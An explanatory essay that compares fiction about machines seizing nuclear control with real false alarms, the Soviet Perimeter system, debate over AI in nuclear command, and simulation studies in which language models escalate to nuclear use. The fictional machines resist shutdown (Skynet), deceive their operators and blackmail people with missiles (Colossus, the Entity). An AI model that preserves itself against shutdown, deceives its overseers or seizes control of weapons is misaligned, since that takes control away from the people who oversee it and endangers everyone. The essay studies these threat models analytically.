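One of the first things Colossus does is report that another such system exists, a Soviet defence computer called Guardian. The machines ask for a link to each other. Both governments agree, the Americans in the film partly because they hope to find out what Guardian can do. The computers begin with simple arithmetic and soon exchange mathematics that no one can follow. The two leaders become alarmed and cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country, and in the novel both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The film's leaders also give in, but too late to save a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite, and the American government tells the press that a missile went off course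 in a test.

Charles Forbin designed Colossus to withstand any attack, but it can force people to obey only by threatening them with missiles, so he sensibly targets the missiles instead of the computer. In the film, technicians would need three years to replace the triggers with fakes during routine maintenance. But Colossus controls both the weapons and the means of checking them, so it notices the sabotage and detonates two missiles as punishment. It has also ordered the execution of the programmers who tried to overload it. It announces that it has prevented war, as its builders intended, and that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends with "Never?"

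Colossus is one of the machines that rule, but its aim may not be entirely its own. Its makers wanted it to prevent war, and it does. They never told it what else they cared about, such as governing themselves, perhaps because they didn't expect those things to conflict with peace. WOPR also pursues a goal that somebody else set. Unlike WOPR, Colossus knows the missiles are real and understands what people will do to avoid being hit by one, so it can bargain. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since it wants them to build it a larger facility (on the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film).

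Few people saw the film when it was new. It earned $308,828 in the cinemas that *Variety* tracked, a tiny fraction of what *WarGames* took 13 years later. If it had much influence, this probably came later, through television, video or other writers. Jones wrote two sequels. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), people need instructions from Mars to overthrow the computer, and they succeed.

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has a much crueller machine. A third world war has become too complicated for people to manage, so the Americans, Russians and Chinese each build a computer to run their side. One of these computers, AM (originally the Allied Mastercomputer), becomes conscious, links itself with the others and kills everybody except five people. It keeps the five alive underground and tortures them because it hates its makers for giving it a mind that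 it can use only to wage war.

AM's motive is revenge, which makes it an exception even among hostile machines. Colossus kills people to make others obey, while AM already has complete control and gains only satisfaction from the suffering it causes. Nobody can take control back because almost nobody is left. One of the prisoners manages to free the other four through death, and AM turns him into a creature that cannot harm itself. The story is about what a conscious weapon might feel. Ellison spends little time on how the military lost control, and his only explanation for why a government might hand over its arsenal is that the war had become too complex for people to manage.

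### Machines that want to survive

The *Terminator* films give different accounts of how Skynet got nuclear weapons and what provoked it. People tend to merge them into a single story in which Skynet becomes self-aware, someone tries to shut it down, and it launches the missiles.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, repeats what others have told him about Skynet, a network of defence computers built for SAC and NORAD and "trusted to run it all". It came to see every human being as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. Reese doesn't say why people trusted it. He also doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off, so in this version Skynet attacks without any provocation that survivors knew of.

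*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet came to control nuclear weapons and why it used them. The company Cyberdyne fits its computers to stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews. Because of this record, Congress funds Skynet, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet starts running on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it launches missiles at Russia, expecting the Russians to strike back and kill its enemies in America.

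The bombers' perfect record is probably the most believable reason for delegation in any of these stories, because a careful committee would ask for that kind of evidence. But the record only showed how well the computers flew aeroplanes. Nobody had tried to shut them down while they controlled an arsenal, so it could not show how Skynet would react to a shutdown.

Skynet's response is odd for a machine that wants to survive, because it invites a nuclear attack on the country where most of its hardware presumably stands. The choice makes sense only if Skynet thinks that shutdown would certainly kill it and that it has a better chance of surviving a war. In that case, the operators could have removed its motive by convincing it that they would leave it running, though it's hard to see how they could have done so in the time available or why Skynet should have believed them. Skynet could also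 have fired a single missile as a threat, as Colossus does. Killing most people immediately also seems poorly planned, since Skynet later needs human captives as slave labour.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), an in-house software developer for the American military is building Skynet to make strategic decisions and protect military networks. A computer virus is spreading through those networks, but General Brewster, who runs the project, is reluctant to connect Skynet to everything. His superior in Washington wants the problem solved at once and asks for reassurance that Brewster will still control Skynet if Skynet controls the military. Brewster says he will and connects it. The virus turns out to be Skynet, which has created the emergency that persuades people to give it control of the weapons.

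Skynet gets its power through a considered policy in the 1991 film, but in the 2003 film people decide to hand it over within a few minutes, while they are trying to fix something else. The heroes of the 1991 film try to prevent the war by blowing up Cyberdyne's research. In the 2003 film, the heroes look for Skynet's central computer and discover that it doesn't have one, because the program is running on thousands of machines around the world.

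Later *Terminator* films again change how people hand over control to the machine. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that will link all of its customers' devices, and part of the public is looking forward to it. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have succeeded in preventing Skynet, but an unrelated system called Legion, built for cyberwarfare, destroys the world instead. The film could have done more with this idea, which implies that the fault lay in the demand for such systems, and that if one company's laboratory were destroyed, a similar machine would be built under another name.

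The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), differs from all of these because no government puts it in charge of nuclear weapons. It began as a cyber weapon for sabotaging a new Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. It deceives the crew into firing a torpedo that comes back and sinks the submarine. It then escapes into the world's networks, where it can imitate voices and falsify what intelligence agencies see.

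The world's governments might have cooperated to destroy the Entity, which requires its original source code, still in the wreck, but each would rather have the Entity for itself. The hero, Ethan Hunt, spends much of both films keeping the key to the code away from his own side. The Entity survives because nobody powerful wants it gone until it is nearly too late, unlike Colossus, which survives because its builders protected it too well.

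*The Final Reckoning* introduces a gradual takeover to this line of stories. The Entity captures the nuclear powers' command systems one after another, and the American president, Erika Sloane, has about three days before it controls them all. She and her advisers must consider whether to fire first, while the United States can still fire its missiles. The leaders of any other country that still controlled its weapons would face the same question, and each would have to wonder what the others had decided. So the Entity could cause a nuclear war before it had the power to launch one. Sloane refuses to strike. The film then returns to a more familiar pattern, as the Entity gains control of every arsenal and Hunt's team traps it on a portable drive just before the launch.

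The motive of the Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, remains vague. It demands access to a secure data bunker in South Africa so that it can survive the nuclear war it is planning, but it would not need the bunker if it did not start the war. Perhaps it wants to kill humans because only they could delete it, which would be roughly Skynet's reasoning.

### The stories compared

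The table lists the works by date. Where a novel and its film tell the same story, they share a row.

| Work | Year | Machine's aim | Reason for delegation | How people lose control | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Safe* | 1962, film 1964 | None | Electronics carry coded orders to distant bombers | A fault sends the attack code, and crews distrust recalls | Moscow and New York burn |
| *Dr. Strangelove* | 1964 | None | Automatic revenge is cheap and hard to doubt | Any attempt to disarm the machine sets it off | The doomsday machine goes off |
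| *Colossus* | 1966, film 1970 | Peace under its own rule | A computer has no emotions | Its makers have made it impregnable | Colossus rules the world |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Revenge | The war is too complex for people | AM wakes up and links with its rivals | AM keeps one victim alive |
| *The Terminator* | 1984 | Removing people as a threat | Reese gives none | Skynet decides in a microsecond | The war still lies ahead |
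| *Terminator 2* | 1991 | Survival | Crewless bombers performed perfectly | Operators try to shut Skynet down | The heroes destroy the research and hope |
| *Terminator 3* | 2003 | Destroying people as its enemy | Only Skynet can stop a virus quickly | Skynet is the virus | The war begins |
| *WarGames: The Dead Code* | 2008 | None beyond its task of finding terrorists | A program can watch many players | RIPLEY misreads data and takes over a drone | WOPR teaches it futility |
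| *Mission: Impossible* (last two films) | 2023, 2025 | Survival and control | None, since it seizes the weapons | It captures arsenals one at a time | Hunt's team traps it |

The people in these stories most often hand over control because they trust the computer to be reliable. They expect it to be calmer than a president, more certain to retaliate than a politician or better at flying than a pilot. Speed clearly drives the decision only in *Terminator 3*, where the urgency comes from a computer virus rather than incoming missiles. This is surprising, because real officials worried about short missile flight times, which could have given writers a sympathetic reason for automation.

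Most of the stories also concentrate everything in one computer. This gives the audience somebody to argue with and the heroes somewhere to go, such as Colossus's mountain or the Entity's sunken submarine. Even after *Terminator 3* had done away with Skynet's core, a *Terminator* theme-park show from the 1990s still had a hero blow one up inside a giant metal pyramid. The comic *The Terminator: Tempest* is cleverer. The resistance destroys Skynet's master control and expects the war to end, but the separate parts of the network fight on because they don't need a leader, and nobody is left who could surrender.

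The takeover usually comes suddenly. Skynet takes a microsecond in one film and less than a month of service in another, and Colossus starts making demands almost as soon as it is switched on. People in these stories therefore go from full confidence to catastrophe, rarely with a minor accident to learn from. *WarGames* is unusual because NORAD has one false alarm before the serious one.

Machines in these works much more rarely do harm by giving bad advice that a person accepts. The crew of the *Sevastopol* accept such advice when they fire at an enemy that isn't there, and General Brewster comes close, but in both cases the machine is lying. None of the works in the table has a plot that depends on a tired officer believing a program's honest mistake. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*, and it is probably too undramatic for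 a film about the end of the world.

Isaac Asimov's 1961 story "The Machine That Won the War" describes the reverse. Three leaders talk after a victory that everyone credits to the computer Multivac. The man who supplied its data confesses that he made up figures because he didn't trust the reports. The man who interpreted its output confesses that he altered the answers because he didn't trust the machine. The leader who received the advice didn't trust it either and tossed a coin instead. Multivac had no influence on the war, although all three men formally consulted it.

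In two novels from just after *WarGames*, people make the error instead of a computer. William Prochnau's *Trinity's Child* (1983), which became the television film *By Dawn's Early Light* in 1990, is about attempts to stop an accidental nuclear attack from escalating. A cabinet member who has suddenly become president listens to a military adviser who wants to go on to total war. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy destroys the enemy's planet while commanding a real fleet that he believes is a simulation. Like WOPR, he fails to distinguish a game from a real war. His officers deceive him deliberately because they think he would hesitate if he knew.

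Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) departs furthest from the usual pattern, because no computer in it controls weapons or has goals of its own. A single missile is heading for Chicago. Nobody knows who fired it, because the warning system missed the launch, and the interceptors fail to stop it. The president has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom, and the film ends before he decides. He follows the proper procedure, with his advisers on the line, but lacks the information he would need to choose well. Leaving the decision to a person therefore hardly helps, whereas *WarGames* encourages its audience to think that doing so would make things all right.

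Stories in which several systems interact are also uncommon, and most that begin with more than one soon reduce them to one. Colossus and Guardian merge, AM absorbs its rivals, and WOPR defeats RIPLEY. The animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024) introduces an AI that competes with Skynet, but this is still a contest between two characters rather than a case of two systems that each work as designed and together produce something neither side planned.

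The oldest films come closest to that. In *Fail-Safe*, the American fault would have done no harm if Soviet jamming had not prevented Grady from checking his order. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Americans cannot recall one of their bombers, and its bomb sets off a machine that the Soviets cannot stop. The machine would have done nothing if no bomb had fallen, and without the machine the two governments might still have negotiated after a single bomb. The Americans do not learn that the machine exists until their bombers are on the way.

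## Real nuclear command compared with the stories

NORAD's computers falsely indicated Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, while the writers of *WarGames* were working on their script. A Soviet warning system gave a similar false alarm in September 1983, less than four months after the film opened. These cases are a good test of what the stories assumed, because each time officers had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a report of incoming missiles.

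### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its new warning computers, known as 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. People still tell the story that way, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. After a review board had investigated for four months, Hartinger (1980), the general who became the model for Beringer in *WarGames*, told the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

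*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified file built around a memo by Harold Brown, the defence secretary, contains the official account given to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was not real, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. The computers had automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts, but officers there also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute they noticed that it didn't match the picture. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had found nothing. The satellites had detected no launches either. The officers dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, but by then ten fighters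 had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which did not have him on board.

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. David Wright, a former contributor to the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that missile and bomber crews did go on alert. Brown was closer to the events and was writing secretly to a president who could check his account, but he was also defending his own department. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six. It also claims that the incident inspired *WarGames*, but it wrongly dates the film to 1980, and the screenwriters had begun in 1979 with a different story.

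The most famous part of the episode is probably the least reliable. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. Odom called again to report 2,200, then cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, but other accounts put the November alarm in the middle of the morning, Washington time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call Odom did receive at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. He also listened in on the conference of 3 June 1980. The story Gates tells may combine memories of more than one of these alarms.

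NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused because they lacked the money. After the 1979 alarm, they paid for a test centre outside the mountain. One of the less dramatic failures in *WarGames*, the missing barrier between simulation and live system, therefore closely resembles what happened at NORAD. However, the officers in 1979 could check the warning against other sources within a minute, while those in the film have nothing to compare it with because all the data passes through WOPR.

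### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had seen no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its alert crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. Then the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. After a pause SAC's screens showed land-based missiles on the way, and some time later the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines.

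Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

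NORAD's staff could not see what had gone wrong because they had no display of NORAD's outgoing messages. Three days later they ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and SAC's crews returned to their aircraft and started the engines. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail in later tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and added error checks and a display of outgoing messages.

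Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 it told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because nobody was near to ordering a launch and a bomber crew can turn its engines off, but the Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations and begun its own. When journalists asked about this risk, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

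Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same error could have gone further at a worse moment, such as during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. This is quite plausible, since in March 1980 four missiles that the Soviets fired in a training exercise led to a threat assessment conference because one seemed to be heading for the United States. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite worry, which the films hardly touch, that officers busy tracing an error might not recognise a real attack that arrived in the middle of it.

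### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the satellites' control bunker, south of Moscow. A siren sounded, and the computer gave the report its highest rating for reliability. Within minutes the system reported four more missiles.

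Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles made no sense to him because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The operators watching the satellite's picture could not make out a missile. The ground radars also detected nothing, but they could not have detected a missile until well after he had to decide. He admitted that he had not been certain and put the odds at about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

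No declassified file on the night of Petrov's false alarm compares with the American ones. The story became public in the 1990s and rests mostly on interviews with Petrov and the recollections of General Yury Votintsev, a senior commander. Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report it up the chain of command. He had no missiles to launch, although popular versions sometimes describe him as the man who refused to launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, although the Soviet Union did have radars for checking the satellites. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

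Petrov's main argument would not have worked in November 1979, when the screens showed an attack of a believable size. The check against radar data that exposed the 1979 error could not have helped Petrov in time, because his radars could not yet have detected anything. People used their judgement to stop both alarms, but they relied on different evidence, and it is easy to imagine a false alarm that offers neither kind. For example, a large simulated attack that also appeared in the radar data would have been much harder to dismiss.

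### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners worried that an American strike might kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s they introduced Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. The National Security Archive relies for its description mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Together with other accounts, it gives roughly the following sequence:

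1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, shocks in the ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the military command.
4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
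5. The officers can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

Perimeter is called semi-automatic because officers are part of the system. According to Hoffman, the Soviets considered a version without people and decided not to build it. They apparently did not want to leave the last decision to a machine, and the false alarm of 1983 suggests that they were right not to rely on their sensors alone.

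Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader who saw an unclear warning might otherwise feel that he had to launch at once, before he was killed. He could instead switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. This purpose also makes Perimeter's secrecy less absurd than that of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, because Perimeter could reassure the Soviet leader whether or not the Americans knew about it. Yarynich's argument depends on the leader trusting the system and remembering, with only minutes to decide, that he can wait.

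Accounts differ on how much the officers in the bunker decide. Some treat them as a safeguard because they could refuse to launch. But by the time they received authority, they would know that bombs had fallen and that their commanders were silent, and they would have trained to launch in exactly that situation. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied command systems, was uneasy that so few people held launch orders in such an automated system. It is also unclear whether someone has to switch Perimeter on or part of it is always running. In December 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it existed and was on duty, a claim no outsider can verify. A few months later, in 2012, the National Security Archive wrote that it might have operated as late as the early 1990s.

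### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing the time between warning and impact so much that a president might not have time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, using choices the president had made in advance. This system would have had to act faster than Perimeter, which waits for explosions and then passes the decision to officers. Lowther and McGiffin expected comparisons with the doomsday machine, WOPR and Skynet, and replied that such science fiction was quickly becoming reality.

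Most replies were hostile. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the proposal, saying he wanted AI nearly everywhere in the Defense Department but not in nuclear command. Luke O'Brien argued on the same website that the United States should not pursue a Dead Hand of its own.

Shorter flight times are a real problem because they leave a president less time to think. But submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so the United States could still retaliate if it didn't respond within minutes. Airborne command posts and clear rules of succession also address the fear that the president will be dead, at much lower risk than automating the decision to launch.

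The false alarms count against the proposal as well. In November 1979 people needed up to six minutes to dismiss an attack that did not exist, and a machine built to respond before the missiles landed might have had less time than that. A well-designed system might have compared the sensors itself and found the mismatch in a second, but its designers could not have trained it on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. They would have had to foresee its errors in advance, and NORAD's engineers did not foresee that a line-check message could look like an attack.

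### AI in nuclear command today

Much about the present American system is secret, and two recent accounts disagree about its use of AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written after he retired, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he expected AI to enter the American systems over the next decade. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that AI was already entering them.

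The public evidence supports a position in between. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who headed U.S. Strategic Command, SAC's successor in nuclear matters, told the Senate that AI was central to modernising nuclear command, but that people would keep the final decision. He meant using AI to collect and process data, share it with allies and support decisions. This is a stated intention, and Shanahan quotes a similar passage from the testimony. Shanahan's claim that there is no evidence therefore holds only if "directly" means something narrow, such as authorising a launch.

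Saltini and colleagues infer a lot, as they openly acknowledge. They cite agreements that let researchers at the American nuclear-weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those laboratories do not run the warning network. They also expect a new naval data link to include AI, although its manufacturer doesn't mention any.

They expect AI mainly in three kinds of work:

- Warning sensors produce far more data than people can look at. AI could separate a missile launch from harmless sources of heat, or a warhead from a decoy.
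- Sorting and combining the data comes next. AI could do this faster than existing software, add intelligence reports and perhaps reduce the number of false alarms.
- In decision support, AI could propose responses within moments and keep reordering the list of targets as new information arrives. Existing software can already compose the coded launch order once a person has decided.

Some of these uses of AI could make nuclear war less likely. Shanahan accepts that better warning might be stabilising, and a program that recognised sunlit clouds would have spared Petrov from having to judge whether the alarm was real. These uses don't require AI to launch anything, but they all affect the information the president sees when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

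### Why specialists worry about the person

Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, is well established outside nuclear command. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers performed a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the system's software.

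Shanahan considers automated launch the gravest risk, but also one that specialists understand well and governments can fairly easily prohibit. A misleading recommendation is harder to prohibit because it may come from a system that nobody regards as nuclear. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an adversary's troop movements, and the summary might influence a briefing that affects how the president interprets an ambiguous warning. The president would still make the decision, but without knowing that AI had contributed to it. Shanahan points out that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask whether it had. He wants officials to disclose any use of such models in assessments that support nuclear options.

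Better software might even make the bias worse, as an example with invented figures shows. NORAD's spokesmen estimated in 1980 that equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose serious false alarms come twice a year and a real attack once a century. Then only about one alarm in 200 is real, and officers who have seen many false ones will know to be suspicious. Now suppose AI reduces the false alarms to one every ten years. About one alarm in 11 is then real, so an alarm is still much more likely to be false. But most officers on duty will never have seen a false one, and they may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system doesn't make mistakes.

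Combining the data could also weaken the American rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree. If the same AI program interprets both, a single error could make them seem to agree. In 1980 SAC's officers became suspicious because NORAD's messages disagreed with a separate feed from some of the sensors. A clear combined picture on one screen would be easier to read, but it might remove that kind of disagreement.

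People left alone can also be unreliable. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but under stress some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Trusting the computers more would have helped, but an officer with a few minutes and no second source has little basis for judging whether a computer is right.

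### Which assumptions hold

*WarGames* was right that a simulation could appear on live warning screens and that officers would at first take it seriously. *Fail-Safe* was right that a small electronic fault could set off military preparations, and that a sensible procedure could keep them going after people knew the alarm was false, as happened on a small scale with the Pacific Command's aircraft. The motive for building the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* was also realistic. Governments have wanted retaliation to be certain even after their leaders are dead, and one secretly built a system for that purpose.

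The computers at NORAD and in Petrov's bunker had no motives like the fictional machines' desire to win or survive. The real equipment failed because it was badly tested or cheaply made, or because clouds set off false alarms, and the fixes were ordinary, such as a separate test centre and a new message format. WOPR and Skynet each run the whole American system, but no single real computer did, which is largely why officers could find the errors. Perimeter is closer to the fiction because it links sensors to launch orders, but by most accounts it has people between the two.

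The stories are also misleading about how a disaster would begin. Their machines mostly go wrong all at once, whereas NORAD had many small failures. GAO found in 1985 that false reports were still occurring after the repairs. Each failure was a chance to learn, though Sagan doubts that officials learned as much as they should have.

Having a person in charge helps make the system safe, but it is not enough. Officers stopped all three false alarms, and it isn't obvious that any machine of the time would have done better. But the officers had time to think and a reason to doubt what they saw, and in the American cases they also had other data to check it against. A government could keep its promise that a human will always decide and still leave that person with none of these.

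## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Shanahan worried that advice from language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might influence a president who did not know where it came from. Researchers cannot study this in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put models in charge of imaginary countries in simulations. The models often escalate and sometimes use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the models and how much from the simulations.

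### Eight countries and five models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead a country for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 from Anthropic and Llama-2-Chat from Meta. Each model played ten times in each of three scenarios, one beginning with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with neither.

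The researchers scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. The scores follow the formula 2^*x* − 4, with *x* running from 1 to 6, so the gaps between them widen as the actions get worse. For each turn, the researchers added up each country's points and averaged the totals across countries.

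All five models escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. GPT-3.5's escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of actions by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. The average score doesn't show some of these differences, because one nuclear attack counts the same as five acts of non-violent escalation. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons.

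GPT-4-Base was the only one of the five models without *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In the policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) called its decisions the most escalatory and took this as a sign of how important such training is. GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory in its use of nuclear attacks, but GPT-3.5, which had the training, had a slightly worse average escalation score in all three scenarios.

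In an episode that many reports mentioned, GPT-4-Base also gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning, from "It is a period of civil war" to the Death Star, while playing a country called Orange. The paper includes this in an appendix on the model's aberrant behaviour. The actions listed beside the text are peaceful ones, a defence agreement and peace negotiations with another country. Elsewhere the model addressed its thoughts to someone called Morpheus, presumably the character in *The Matrix*, and once it wrote only "blahblah blahblah blah".

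The episode did happen, but *Star Wars* did not lead the model to launch anything. Vice's *AI launches nukes in worrying war simulation* misattributed the text to GPT-4, a separate model that escalated much less in the paper. Salon (2024) wondered whether an AI might treat the film's script "like international relations policy". More likely, the base model was just continuing its prompt, since a description of hostile powers resembles the start of a space opera. When GPT-4-Base did choose nuclear attacks, its stated reasons included "We have it! Let's use it" and "I just want to have peace in the world." Rivera and colleagues warn that such statements probably don't reveal why the model made its choice.

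They suggested that the models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how wars start than about how countries avoid them. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the team, repeated this explanation in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), an article about AI in the Pentagon. She said the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", the Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons, but that nobody really knew why. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) and still regarded the question as open.

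### Kenneth Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more detailed game. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two countries modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had far more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and an unpredictable leader. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

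On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. To simulate accidents, Payne's program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing any action chosen at the nuclear levels with one up to three steps higher.

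| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | All-out nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Two, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | One, by choice |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

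Payne's best-known result is that 95% of the games, 20 out of 21, included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The 95% may be too high, because Payne counted any game in which a side reached the level of a tactical strike or higher, and two of the higher levels are threats against cities, which a country can make without firing anything. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. The paper supports this much milder claim too, since both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Actual use was still clearly common, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning its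 forces to where they had started, in about 7% of choices.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in only one of six games and lost to both rivals. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game. On what turned out to be the last turn of one game, it ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. This accident resembles *Fail-Safe* more than *WarGames*, though nobody in *Fail-Safe* ordered an attack.

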